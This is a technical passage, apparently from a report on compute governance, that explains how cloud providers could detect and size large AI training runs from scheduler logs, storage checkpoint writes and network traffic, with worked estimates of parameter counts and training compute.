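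Pipeline traffic may be easier to use. Without interleaving, each boundary between groups of layers in the Llama run would have carried 16 transfers forward and 16 back per training step for each copy of the model, in messages large enough to stand out. A pipeline used for inference would also send transfers forward, but would return only small messages, such as newly chosen tokens. The test requires flow records that separate individual transfers and at least one pipeline boundary that crosses a switch.

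## Reading job scheduler records

Copies of a model wait for each other in training but not in inference. A job scheduler therefore has to start every part of a training job together and usually has to restart all of it after a failure, but it can add, remove or replace inference copies one at a time. Its log can help distinguish training from inference even without traffic data.

### What schedulers record

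Slurm and Kubernetes are two widely used schedulers. Slurm comes from scientific supercomputing. Users submit jobs to a queue, and each job normally runs until it finishes. Kubernetes comes from web services and runs programs in small units called pods. It can keep a set number of identical pods running indefinitely and replace any that fail, which suits inference. Kubernetes can also run training.

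Acme, a data centre at Shanghai AI Laboratory, has used Slurm on a cluster called Seren and Kubernetes on one called Kalos. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyses six months of its records. Besides the usual times, chip counts and outcomes, the job log listed each job's working directory and the processors and memory it requested.

Slurm records how each job ended. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2, with about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in total. On RSC-1, 60% of jobs completed, 24% failed because the program returned an error, and 10% were stopped to make room for higher-priority jobs. Slurm recorded a faulty server as the cause for only 0.1%. If a health check ended a job, the system put it back in the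 queue under the same job ID, so one ID could cover several attempts.

None of these fields records the model or the type of work. *OmniPilot* (2026), a paper on a tool that recommends inference settings, searched the Slurm records of 500,000 jobs for inference work and could identify only 903 that resembled vLLM, a popular inference program. The true number may have been much higher, but checking would have required reading users' job scripts, which the researchers avoided for privacy reasons.

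### Why training needs gang scheduling

Gang scheduling means starting all parts of a job together or not at all. If a training job needed 60 servers and started with only 59, the communication library would wait for the missing server before the first step. To avoid this deadlock, the scheduler in *From Detection to Recovery* keeps a job in the queue until it can assign all the servers the job requested.

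*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes a slightly different method on Philly, Microsoft's training service. The scheduler gathered chips for two to three minutes. If it still didn't have enough, it released them and tried again two minutes later.

An inference service meant to run 60 copies of a model can start with 59 and serve slightly fewer users. Kubernetes places pods individually by default, and operators who use it for training usually add gang scheduling. However, the smallest unit that can start alone is a whole copy of the model, which may occupy many chips. A 16-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B needs two H100 servers, and a mixture-of-experts model may need more. *ReviveMoE* (2026) is about recovering large mixture-of-experts services after hardware failures.

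A shared start time is weak evidence of training. Slurm gives any multi-server job all its servers at once, so an inference job submitted through Slurm would start the same way. An analyst can learn more from what happens when a server fails or demand changes.

### A training run as a chain of jobs

A long training run often appears in the log as a series of jobs with the same number of chips and short gaps between them. The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* had 63 servers, 60 for the main training job and three spares. Its log contains 224 multi-server sessions over 73 days. Automatic retries came a median of 11 minutes apart, because the operators had set a delay of about ten minutes. Manual restarts had a median gap of two minutes, but some gaps were as long as 430 minutes.

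The job needed 60 servers and could not run on fewer. Once, some servers did not rejoin the cluster after repairs because nobody had renewed their software licences. That left fewer than 60 free, and retries failed for hours. The developers of K2, a 65-billion-parameter model, also trained on 60 servers but kept four in reserve. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), they replaced a failed server with a spare and relaunched the job from its last checkpoint.

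The chain may have one job ID or many. Meta's system reused the ID after a failed health check, but the team behind the Salamandra models had to submit a new job by hand after every error, according to *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). Meta's clusters also limited every job to seven days, so a longer run needed several jobs even if nothing failed. An analyst therefore has to link the jobs that belong to the same run, for example by looking for jobs from the same account with the same chip count, similar machines and short gaps between them.

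Some restarts may leave no trace in the scheduler's log. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training job on 1,000 chips that started 28 times in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers wanted to change the code or settings. ByteDance now keeps standby machines to replace faulty ones and can update a job's code in place, which avoids rescheduling the whole job. The scheduler might then record one long job despite the restarts.

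The chip count can also change between stages of a project. Wan and colleagues describe starting with fewer copies of the model and adding machines later for longer sequences. These changes should be occasional, whereas an inference service may change size several times a day.

### Services and changing demand

If an inference service adjusts to demand, the number of running copies should rise during busy hours and fall at night. When a server fails, the scheduler should replace one copy while the others keep running.

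In practice, a service may not shrink much when demand falls. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) reports two weeks of activity on a platform with more than 1,000 running model instances and over 10,000 chips. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but chip power remained at 80% and utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Power doesn't directly show how many chips each service held, but it would have fallen much further if the platform had switched off chips in proportion to demand. Either the services kept most of their chips or other work used them overnight.

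A chip count that follows the daily cycle is therefore good evidence of inference, but a constant count is only weak evidence of training. The number of requests also doesn't predict how many chips a service needs. Two models on the platform each received about 9% of requests, but one typically used over 13 times as many chips as the other.

### Job sizes and durations

Job records from Microsoft's Philly cluster provide a baseline from before large language models. Jeon and colleagues studied 96,260 jobs from late 2017, which trained models for tasks such as image and speech recognition. The average job requested 1.9 chips, and about 0.5% of jobs ran for more than a week. Larger jobs tended to run longer. Users stopped 13.5% of jobs, and another 17.2% failed after retries. Together, these two groups used about 55% of all chip time.

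Clusters used to develop language models have a more uneven distribution. Most jobs are small, but a few large ones take most of the cluster's time. The table includes SAKURAONE, the 800-chip cluster that Konishi and colleagues studied while a single project used it to adapt 70-billion-parameter models to medicine.

| Cluster and period | Small jobs | Large jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Kalos, 2023 | evaluation jobs, typically under 4 chips: 92.9% of jobs, 0.8% of chip time | 256 chips or more: over 96% of chip time |
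| Meta RSC-1, 2023–24 | under one server: over 90% of jobs, under 10% of chip time | 256 chips or more: 66% of chip time |
| Meta RSC-2, 2023–24 | under one server: over 90% of jobs, under 10% of chip time | 256 chips or more: 52% of chip time |
| SAKURAONE, 2025 | one server: 76.9% of jobs, 1.8% of chip time | 17 servers (136 chips) or more: 3.3% of jobs, 73.3% of chip time |

Job sizes also differ between clusters in other recent records. *BootSeer* (2025) reports that more than 28,000 jobs on a production cluster requested over 700,000 chips in one week, an average of about 25 per job. *OmniPilot* reports that single-chip jobs made up 81% of demand on the cluster it covers.

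An operator looking for large training runs can ignore most jobs. On Kalos, pretraining accounted for 3.2% of jobs but 94.0% of chip time. On Seren, it accounted for 0.9% of jobs and 69.5% of chip time. However, the researchers classified jobs partly by name, and a cloud provider couldn't rely on names that customers choose.

These clusters are also an incomplete test because their users mainly developed models. Acme ran its inference services on a separate cluster, so its figures don't measure how well job size separates training from inference. A large inference service can occupy thousands of chips for months, as a training run can.

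Most jobs are short. The median on both Acme clusters was two minutes, and fewer than 5% of jobs lasted more than a day. Pretraining jobs ran longest, but frequent failures kept many of them short. On SAKURAONE, 13.6% of jobs using 17 to 32 servers ran for more than a week without stopping. The project used jobs of this size for continued pretraining, then shifted towards jobs of 3 to 16 servers, probably for fine-tuning.

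Some long jobs do almost no computing. *From Detection to Recovery* reports that operators kept suspect servers out of the main training run by starting single-server sessions on them. These sessions occupied one server for 793 hours. Utilization figures, if the log has them, might help identify such placeholders.

A job's final status can also mislead, because a cancelled job may be a successful training run. Cancelled jobs used 73.5% of chip time on SAKURAONE because users set a high limit on training steps and ended runs once they stopped improving. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but used only 0.3% of chip time, since most failed soon after starting.

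### How failures become more frequent with size

If servers fail independently at a constant rate, a job's expected time between failures is

1 / (number of servers × failures per server per day).

Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days on RSC-1. A job on 16,384 chips uses 2,048 eight-chip servers, so

1 / (2,048 × 0.0065) ≈ 0.075 days, or 1.8 hours.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on the same number of chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. On average, the run was interrupted every 2.8 hours, or every 3.1 hours counting only unexpected interruptions. Wan and colleagues cite 2.8 hours as the time between hardware failures, but hardware problems alone interrupted the run about every four hours.

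Dividing 419 by 54 days and 2,048 servers gives a rate of 3.8 per 1,000 server-days. The table applies this rate and RSC-1's to other job sizes. If failures occur at random, the share of uninterrupted stretches longer than a day is e^(−24/T), where T is the expected time between failures in hours. The last column shows this share.

| Chips | Time between failures, RSC-1 rate | Time between failures, Llama rate | Stretches over 24 hours, Llama rate |
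|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 9.6 days | 16.5 days | 94% |
| 1,024 | 29 hours | 49 hours | 62% |
| 4,096 | 7.2 hours | 12.4 hours | 14% |
| 16,384 | 1.8 hours | 3.1 hours | under 0.1% |
| 131,072 | 14 minutes | 23 minutes | almost none |

If each restart creates a new job, a search for jobs longer than a day would find most of the jobs in a 128-chip run but almost none of those in a 16,384-chip run. To find the largest training runs, an operator has to combine each run's jobs before measuring its duration.

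The formula is only a rough guide. Kokolis and colleagues found that it worked well for jobs of more than 32 chips, but smaller jobs were less predictable because users' experiments caused related failures. They also report 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-chip jobs, but with their own failure rate the formula gives 29 hours for that size and 7.2 hours for 4,096 chips. RSC-1's rate also varied over the year, from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days.

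Older runs show similar variation. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* reports one or two chip failures a week for BLOOM, which was trained on 384 chips. This is consistent with the Llama rate, at which a run of that size would have one every five and a half days. Meta's OPT, trained on 992 chips, had over 40 interruptions in two weeks, or about one every eight hours. At the Llama rate, it would have had one every 51 hours.

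A log can also contain many more restarts than failures. The 63-server cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* had 17 recorded failures in 55 days, or one every 3.2 days, but its 224 sessions averaged one every 7.8 hours. One fault could lead to a long series of failed attempts, as in one case where training ran for 25.4 hours and the next 30 attempts all failed. An analyst should therefore count a burst of short jobs as one interruption, and shouldn't estimate a job's size from the spacing of its restarts.

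The share of a job that stops after a failure distinguishes training from inference better than the number of failures does. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had about eight failures a day, and one failed chip could force all 16,384 to restart. If the same number of chips served the model in 1,024 copies of 16 chips each, with the same failure rate, each failure would normally stop only one copy, or 0.1% of the chips.

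This test works only if the records include enough failures. At the Llama rate, a week of records for a 1,024-chip training run would contain three or four failures, while a 128-chip job could easily finish without any. The test also doesn't work if a service has only one copy of its model.

### When the customer runs the scheduler

The main limit of this evidence is that a customer who rents whole machines can run a private copy of Slurm or Kubernetes on them. The provider then has only a record of which machines the customer rented and when.

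If Meta had rented the 2,048 servers for its Llama run in this way, the provider could have recorded the 54 days as a single entry. None of the 466 interruptions would have appeared, because a customer normally keeps the machines while a job restarts. A reservation for inference could look the same if the customer rented enough chips for the busiest hour and kept them overnight.

The allocation record gives the number and type of chips and the length of the rental, which limit how much computing the customer could have done. The provider may also know when it replaced a broken server, but not whether the customer's other servers stopped at the same time. To find out, it could check whether the flow records show traffic between the chips stopping across the whole reservation, then resuming with the same step time.

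## Reading checkpoint writes on the storage system

A customer who runs a private scheduler may still save checkpoints on the provider's storage. Large training runs normally save them at fairly regular intervals, so the provider can use its storage log to detect a run within what otherwise looks like one long reservation.

### What a checkpoint contains

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that ByteDance uses to save checkpoints. Most of the data comes from the chips, which hold the weights and the optimizer's state. Smaller items, such as the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the run's position in the training data, come from the servers' main memory.

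Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. In a common mixed-precision setup, the chips compute with 16-bit weights, while the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy so that rounding doesn't erase small updates.

| Saved for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 |
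| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 14 |

This is two bytes less than training needs in memory, because the job can discard the gradient after each step. For Llama 3.1 405B, the checkpoint size is

(405 × 10^9) × 14 bytes ≈ 5.7 TB.

Published checkpoint sizes agree with this formula. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* gives 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is exactly 14 bytes per parameter. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, lists 912 GB for a model of that size and 5.29 TB for one with 405 billion parameters. These figures are about 13 bytes per parameter, but they would match 14 if MLCommons counts in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger.

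### The pattern in the storage log

All copies of the model have the same weights, so a job needs to save only one, and each chip usually writes a different part of it. If Meta had divided the 5.7 TB evenly among 16,384 chips, each would have written about 346 MB, which is within Meta's reported range of 1 MB to 4 GB.

The log should therefore show many servers starting to write at about the same time, with a similar total in each burst. Lockwood, in *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, a 2026 talk, used this pattern to find training jobs from storage records alone. Lockwood works for VAST Data, which supplies storage to AI clouds. The method has three steps:

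1. Find moments when the write rate peaks and the amount of stored data grows.
2. Group peaks whose intervals differ by a factor of no more than 1.5, and discard noise.
3. Join groups into one job if their intervals differ by a factor of no more than two and no gap lasts seven days or longer.

Lockwood found 931 jobs this way on 22 clusters from four cloud providers. He looked only at clusters of more than 1,024 chips that were already known to do training, and selected jobs that had a cluster to themselves. The result shows that an operator can separate one training job from the next, but doesn't measure how often the method would mistake other work for training.

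Production systems save checkpoints at very different intervals. *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed five large ByteDance jobs that saved every 200 or 500 steps. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) studied 85,000 checkpoints from 40 runs, including one with an estimated 800 billion parameters. The table converts steps to minutes and estimates checkpoint size at 14 bytes per parameter where the source gives none.

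| Run | Checkpoint size | Interval | Time to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 405 billion parameters, 8,960 chips | 5.7 TB, calculated | not given | 51 seconds |
| ByteDance, large text model | 5–10 TB | 28 minutes | 26 seconds |
| ByteDance, small text model | 1–5 TB | 117 minutes | 56 seconds |
| ByteDance, three multimodal models | 1–10 TB | 48–64 minutes | 68–129 seconds |
| VAST customer, 800 billion parameters | 11.2 TB, calculated | 40 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

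The median interval across the 931 jobs was shorter, at 10 minutes. In the 2025 study, checkpoints reached shared storage at 50 to 200 GB per second. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta built a faster system for Llama 3, with 240 PB of storage and a sustained rate of 2 TB per second. At that rate, a 5.7 TB checkpoint would take about three seconds to write.

An analyst can't estimate a job's size from how often it saves. Lockwood found that the number of chips explained only 2% of the variation in save intervals, and model size 8%. In theory, larger jobs should save more often because they fail more often. MLCommons models a save every 9.3 minutes on 16,000 chips and every 1.5 minutes on 100,000. SNIA's *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026) models 2,000 to 2,500 saves a day on 100,000 chips, or one every 35 to 43 seconds.

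### Reads during training

After a restart, the job has to load its last checkpoint. Lockwood lined up 733 restarts and found a burst of reads at the start of each job, followed by periodic writes.

The amount read may be very different from the amount written. In the arrangement Lockwood describes, a few servers read one copy of the checkpoint and broadcast it to the others. But in the five ByteDance jobs that Chen and colleagues studied, servers read about 60 to 250 times as much as they wrote. Each server in the large text job, for example, wrote 7 GB per checkpoint but read 607 GB when loading one, because many servers needed the same data. The timing of a read, and whether the same machines resume writing afterwards, are therefore better evidence of a restart than the amount read.

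Other jobs read checkpoints too. *ByteCheckpoint* reports that over six months, ByteDance's platform loaded checkpoints onto a different arrangement of chips 1,870 times to resume pretraining, 13,080 times to begin another stage of development and 19,844 times to evaluate a model.

Reading the training data produces much less traffic than writing checkpoints, at least for text. At four bytes per token, the whole Llama run would have needed about 11 MB per second. Saving 5.7 TB every 15 minutes, the interval Lockwood suggests for a run like this, would have averaged 6.3 GB per second, almost 600 times as much.

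Some jobs also save the model's raw predictions, called logits, for debugging. In ByteDance's large text job, each server wrote 2 GB of logits at every step, or about 400 GB between checkpoints. In a coarse log, these writes could hide the 7 GB checkpoint writes, but a detailed log would show logit writes every 8.3 seconds, the length of a training step. Chen and colleagues note that developers often stop saving logits once a run is stable.

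### How other workloads use storage

An inference service reads the model's weights when a copy of the model starts. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB in 16-bit precision. New copies may start whenever demand rises, so these reads can recur, although AWS offers a weight cache that can reduce them. The service has no optimizer state to save.

Inference can still use storage heavily, because a service may move old KV caches to storage and reload them when a user continues a conversation. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports that one system in the September 2026 benchmark read KV caches at 1,623 GiB per second, nearly twice the fastest rate for writing checkpoints. Heavy storage traffic alone is therefore not evidence of training. KV-cache traffic should follow users' requests, whereas checkpoint writes come from the whole job at once and have a similar total size each time.

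Evaluating a model during training is harder to distinguish from training itself because it often follows a schedule. At ByteDance, evaluation jobs typically run once every 1,000 training steps on separate clusters. Each job first removes the optimizer state from a checkpoint and merges the remaining pieces into files suitable for inference. For one multimodal model, this step read 2.6 TB and wrote 1.7 TB. An analyst who looked only at writes could mistake the evaluation cluster for a training cluster, but each write follows a large read of a checkpoint that other machines produced.

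Data preparation usually reads far more than it writes. *LLM training without a parallel file system* (Lockwood, 2025) describes it as a large data-analysis job that filters and deduplicates raw data and converts it into tokens, leaving a tenth to a thousandth of the original volume. The job can write results as each part finishes, so its writes need not come in equal bursts from every machine at regular intervals. But scientific simulations, like training, save checkpoints in case they fail. Their storage traffic could look much like that of training, and an analyst would need network records to tell them apart.

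Fine-tuning that updates all the weights can produce checkpoints as large as those from pretraining. LoRA's small added matrices take up much less space. Applying LoRA to two of the attention matrices in each layer of Llama 3.1 405B, with an inner dimension of eight, would train about 51 million parameters. A checkpoint would take about 0.7 GB with optimizer state, or 0.1 GB without it. Writes this small could easily be missed among logs and other files.

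### From checkpoint size to model size

Dividing the size of a checkpoint by the bytes saved per parameter gives the number of parameters. The difficulty is that the log doesn't show what the customer saved. A 5.7 TB checkpoint could come from models of very different sizes:

| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-precision Adam plus a 32-bit running average of the weights | 18 | 315 billion |
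| Mixed-precision Adam | 14 | 405 billion |
| The same without the 16-bit weights | 12 | 470 billion |
| 16-bit weights and 16-bit optimizer averages | 6 | 950 billion |
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 2.8 trillion |

Lockwood assumed 14 bytes per parameter for every run and estimated an error of about 15%. That may be reasonable for large runs with conventional settings, but the error can be much larger. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) measured an 18.0 GiB checkpoint for Llama-3.2-3B, or about six bytes per parameter. Assuming 14 would have put the model at 1.4 billion parameters instead of 3.2 billion.

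If the log records a complete save, and the customer stores weights at no less than two bytes each, dividing the save's size in bytes by two gives an upper limit on the number of parameters. If the save is partial, the model may have more parameters than this limit. *LayerCheck* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that saves only the layers that have changed enough, and reports that it reduced total checkpoint size by up to 22.6 times. The experiments used models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on a single server, so they don't show that large runs save this way.

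An analyst can narrow the range if the customer later exports the weights for inference, because that file should contain only one to four bytes per parameter. The estimate also depends on where the operator counts the bytes. ByteDance's storage system keeps three replicas of a file by default, so counting writes to its disks would triple the estimate. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate includes the parameters of every expert.

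### Methods that make the pattern fainter

With asynchronous checkpointing, training continues while the data travels to storage. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* explains that the chips wait only while they copy their data into the server's main memory, and the processor then uploads it in the background. ByteDance's 405-billion-parameter run paused for 0.59 seconds per save, although each save took 51 seconds to finish. A checkpoint of this kind is therefore unlikely to cause a long gap in network traffic.

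Spreading a write over more time also lowers its peak, but large runs rarely spread it over the whole interval between saves. In Lockwood's 931 jobs, the median job spent 10.8% of that interval writing to shared storage, and only 39 jobs spent more than half. The bursts were still clear enough for the detection method to find, but it might have missed a job that wrote almost continuously.

Developers can reduce the number of bursts by saving often to memory or disks inside the cluster and only occasionally to shared storage. ByteDance's ByteRobust, which Wan and colleagues described in 2025, can save after every step, send a backup to another server's memory, and recover from these copies without remote storage. ByteDance has used it on production clusters, including for a three-month pretraining job.

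These backups move some of the evidence from the storage log to the network. ByteRobust pairs chips that share no tensor, pipeline or data-parallel group, so that the failure of a whole group doesn't destroy both copies. In the Llama run, sending 346 MB per chip at every step would have added only about 2 to 3% to the gradient traffic. But it would have connected chips that would not otherwise have communicated, which could cause errors in a method such as LLMPrism.

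Cloud customers can use similar methods. Messer and Kakurin (2025), in *Save early and often with multi-tier checkpointing*, describe a Google Cloud service that keeps copies in each server's memory and on other servers, and regularly backs them up to Cloud Storage. The service was in preview in June 2025 and aimed mainly at jobs with more than 1,000 servers. AWS's *HyperPod managed tiered checkpointing* describes a comparable service that also periodically saves to durable storage. *TierCheck* (2026) goes further by usually saving only changes and rarely the full state, but the largest model it tested had 40 billion parameters.

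Other systems remove the burst of reads after a failure. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google recovered from copies in memory when it trained its first Gemini models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that training could continue on fewer groups of chips after a failure, losing tens of seconds instead of at least ten minutes. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, tested a related method at Meta on 98,000 chips. Only the copy of the model with the failed chip restarts, and it fetches the current state from other chips while the other copies continue training. The method also weakens the scheduler test based on how much of a job stops after a failure, because losing one copy no longer stops the others.

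AWS made recovery from other chips available to customers in December 2025 (*Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports checkpointless training*, 2025). AWS's *Introducing checkpointless and elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* says Amazon used this method to train its latest Nova models on tens of thousands of chips. These examples show that some of the largest developers use such methods, but they don't show how common the methods are among cloud customers.

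Even when a run can recover entirely from memory, developers may still write checkpoints to durable storage because they need saved models for evaluation and later training stages, or want to be able to return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Meta's system can still write checkpoints to persistent storage. The ByteDance jobs that Chen and colleagues described in July 2026, ten months after the ByteRobust paper, were still saving terabytes to shared storage every 200 or 500 steps.

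## Estimating model size and training compute

A checkpoint's size can bound a model's parameter count, but the EU and California thresholds are set in arithmetic operations. An operator can estimate the number of operations from the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they probably worked. The operator can also estimate it from the approximate number of parameters in the model and tokens it processed.

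The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers may use either if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Developers know their own utilization, model and data, but an operator has to infer all three, so its estimate will usually be less accurate.

### Compute from chips and time

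The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

compute = chips × seconds × peak rate per chip × utilization

For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta published the product of the last two, 400 TFLOP/s. Over the 54 days in which Meta counted interruptions, this gives

16,384 × (4.67 × 10^6) × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other method gives a higher figure for the same model:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

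The two results differ because the 15.6 trillion tokens cover all of pretraining and the 54 days cover only part of it. At the same rate, the full run would have taken 67 days without interruptions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If all 16,384 chips took part throughout, they performed between 2.8 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in the 54 days, enough to process about 11 to 13 trillion tokens.

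An operator would know the H100's peak rate, 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but not the 400 TFLOP/s that Meta achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilization in language-model training at 20 to 60% of peak, citing research from 2022. At that utilization, training compute over the 54 days would be 1.5 to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

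The European Commission assumes 50% utilization in its worked examples. Applying that figure to the 54 days gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the correct total for the whole run only because the assumed utilization is too high, the period is too short, and the two errors cancel.

Utilization falls short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations can't start until others finish. Meta's utilization ranged from 38% to 43% during pretraining. It fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384 because Meta kept the total batch the same, which left each copy of the model with less work per step.

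An operator could narrow the range by running benchmarks on similar jobs. Li and colleagues found that utilization during computation stayed about the same on 1, 16, 32 and 64 chips when each chip held about 2.4 billion parameters and the micro-batch size was fixed. It changed when they varied either setting. A measurement on one chip could therefore help estimate utilization on a larger job, but only if the operator had a good idea of how the customer had divided the model. The measurement would also leave out time lost to communication and idle pipeline stages.

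If the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission's guidelines recommend calculating compute for each period separately and adding the results. For Llama, this would mean separate calculations for the 8,192-chip and 16,384-chip configurations.

### What the 6ND rule leaves out

Researchers often call the second method the 6ND rule, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The rule omits the part of the attention calculation that compares each token with earlier tokens in the same sequence, and this work grows with sequence length. In a standard model, each layer has about 12h² parameters, where h is the hidden size, and the comparisons increase the arithmetic by a fraction of roughly s/(12h) for a sequence of s tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, the increase is about 4% at 8,192 tokens and 67% at 131,072.

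Only about 5% of Llama's training used long sequences, so they had little effect on total compute. Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the simple rule for most training and more detailed formulas when most sequences exceed about 100,000 tokens.

The European Commission considers the rule suitable for a dense model whose parameter count is far greater than one-twelfth of its context length in tokens. Nearly every language model would pass this test. Llama would pass easily at 131,072 tokens, even though the rule would miss about 40% of the arithmetic at that length. A better test compares the sequence length with 12 times the hidden size.

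### Parameters from gradient traffic

To use the 6ND rule, an operator first needs N. Gradient traffic can supply it, because its volume depends on the number of parameters and not on the number of tokens. The data-parallel formula from the earlier discussion of training traffic can be rearranged as

N = V × pt / (2 × 2(d − 1)/d),

where V is the number of bytes each chip sends in gradient exchanges per step, d is the number of copies of the model, and pt is the number of chips that hold one copy. The operator doesn't have to know p and t separately. If the flow records show 16,384 chips in gradient groups of 128, there are 128 copies, and each copy occupies 16,384 / 128 = 128 chips.

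With 16-bit gradients and a ring all-reduce, each Llama chip would send about 12.6 GB per step. Working backwards takes three operations:

1. Dividing 12.6 GB by the ring factor of 1.98 gives about 6.3 GB of gradients per chip.
2. Dividing by two bytes per gradient gives about 3.2 billion parameters per chip.
3. Multiplying by the 128 chips in one copy gives 405 billion parameters.

The calculation gives the right answer because it assumes the right number of bytes per parameter. In a real job, the customer chooses that number. A program that replaces the all-reduce with a reduce-scatter for the gradients and an all-gather for the weights can use a different precision for each. *TorchTitan* (2024) describes a training system built on PyTorch that defaults to 16 bits for the weights and 32 bits for the gradients.

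To save memory, a chip may discard the weights it received from other chips after the forward pass, but it then has to gather them again for the backward pass. Meta kept the weights, which avoided the second all-gather.

If B is the total number of bytes per parameter in all these exchanges, the formula becomes

N = V × pt × d / ((d − 1) × B).

Meta used 32-bit gradients and 16-bit weights, so B is six and each chip would have sent about 18.8 GB per step. The table shows what an analyst would infer from that figure under different assumptions.

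| Assumed exchanges in each step | B | Traffic per chip for a 405-billion-parameter model | Parameters inferred from 18.8 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit gradients, 8-bit weights | 3 | 9.4 GB | 810 billion |
| 16-bit gradients, 16-bit weights | 4 | 12.6 GB | 608 billion |
| 32-bit gradients, 16-bit weights | 6 | 18.8 GB | 405 billion |
| 32-bit gradients, 16-bit weights gathered twice | 8 | 25.1 GB | 304 billion |

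Detailed flow records could rule out some of these possibilities. If the analyst can separate the gradient exchange from the weight exchange, and the gradient exchange is twice as large, the two must use different precisions. However, 32-bit gradients with 16-bit weights would produce the same ratio as 16-bit gradients with 8-bit weights, so the ratio alone wouldn't determine the model's size.

Misreading the traffic can cause larger errors. If the analyst counted 8.6 GB of pipeline transfers as gradients, the estimate would rise from 405 to about 590 billion parameters. If part of the gradient exchange stayed inside a 64-chip rack, as in the earlier example, the estimate could be too low by a factor of about eight. The analyst should also average V over all pipeline stages, because they don't always hold the same number of parameters. Meta, for instance, gave the first and last stages one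 layer fewer than the others.

### Compute and tokens per step

The number of parameters doesn't give the training compute without the number of tokens, and flow records don't count tokens. They do give the step time, which the analyst can recover from the gaps between gradient exchanges. The hardware method then gives the compute for one step:

16,384 × (4 × 10^14) × 6.2 ≈ 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP.

This result requires no knowledge of the model. Multiplying it by the number of steps gives the job's total compute, excluding time when the chips were rented but not training. The batch size can change during a run, so the analyst should measure the step time again whenever the pattern changes.

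The same 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP could come from a small model processing many tokens or a large model processing few. The analyst can find the number of tokens only after estimating N:

(4.1 × 10^19) / (6 × 405 × 10^9) ≈ 16.8 million tokens.

If utilization is between 20 and 60% and the model has between 304 and 608 billion parameters, the estimate could be anywhere from about 5.5 to 33 million tokens. Using this estimate to calculate 6ND would only return the 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP that the analyst started with, so it would not be an independent check on the compute.

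Pipeline traffic could provide a more independent check. If Llama's pipeline had no interleaving and the chips in each tensor-parallel group sent different parts of each message, each copy of the model would send about 4.3 GB forward across every stage boundary per step. Each token takes up 2h bytes, where h is the hidden size, so the analyst needs to know h to convert this volume into tokens.

The hidden size h is easier to guess than the number of parameters N. If a model has about 12h² parameters per layer, h is proportional to the cube root of the product of N and the ratio of h to the number of layers. This ratio is 128, 102 and 130 in the Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For a 405-billion-parameter model, ratios between 102 and 130 imply a hidden size of 15,100 to 16,400, and therefore 16.8 to 18.2 million tokens per step. By the 6ND rule, utilization would be 41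 to 44%.

This check can expose large mistakes about the layout. If each chip held eight separate chunks of layers, every token would cross each boundary eight times. An analyst who overlooked this would get a utilization of more than 300%, which is impossible. Overlooking a factor of two would give 81%, well above the usual range. But an error in the other direction could give a plausible 20%, so the check catches overestimates better than underestimates.

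### Correcting for mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only the active parameters, which are those in its chosen experts and in the parts that all tokens share. However, different tokens in a batch use different experts, and the copies of every expert have to combine their gradients, so gradient traffic reflects the total number of parameters. The size of a full checkpoint does too. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using only active parameters for N in the 6ND rule.

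Suppose a model has 405 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. With 16.8 million tokens per step, the compute is

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (16.8 × 10^6) ≈ 4.0 × 10^18 FLOP.

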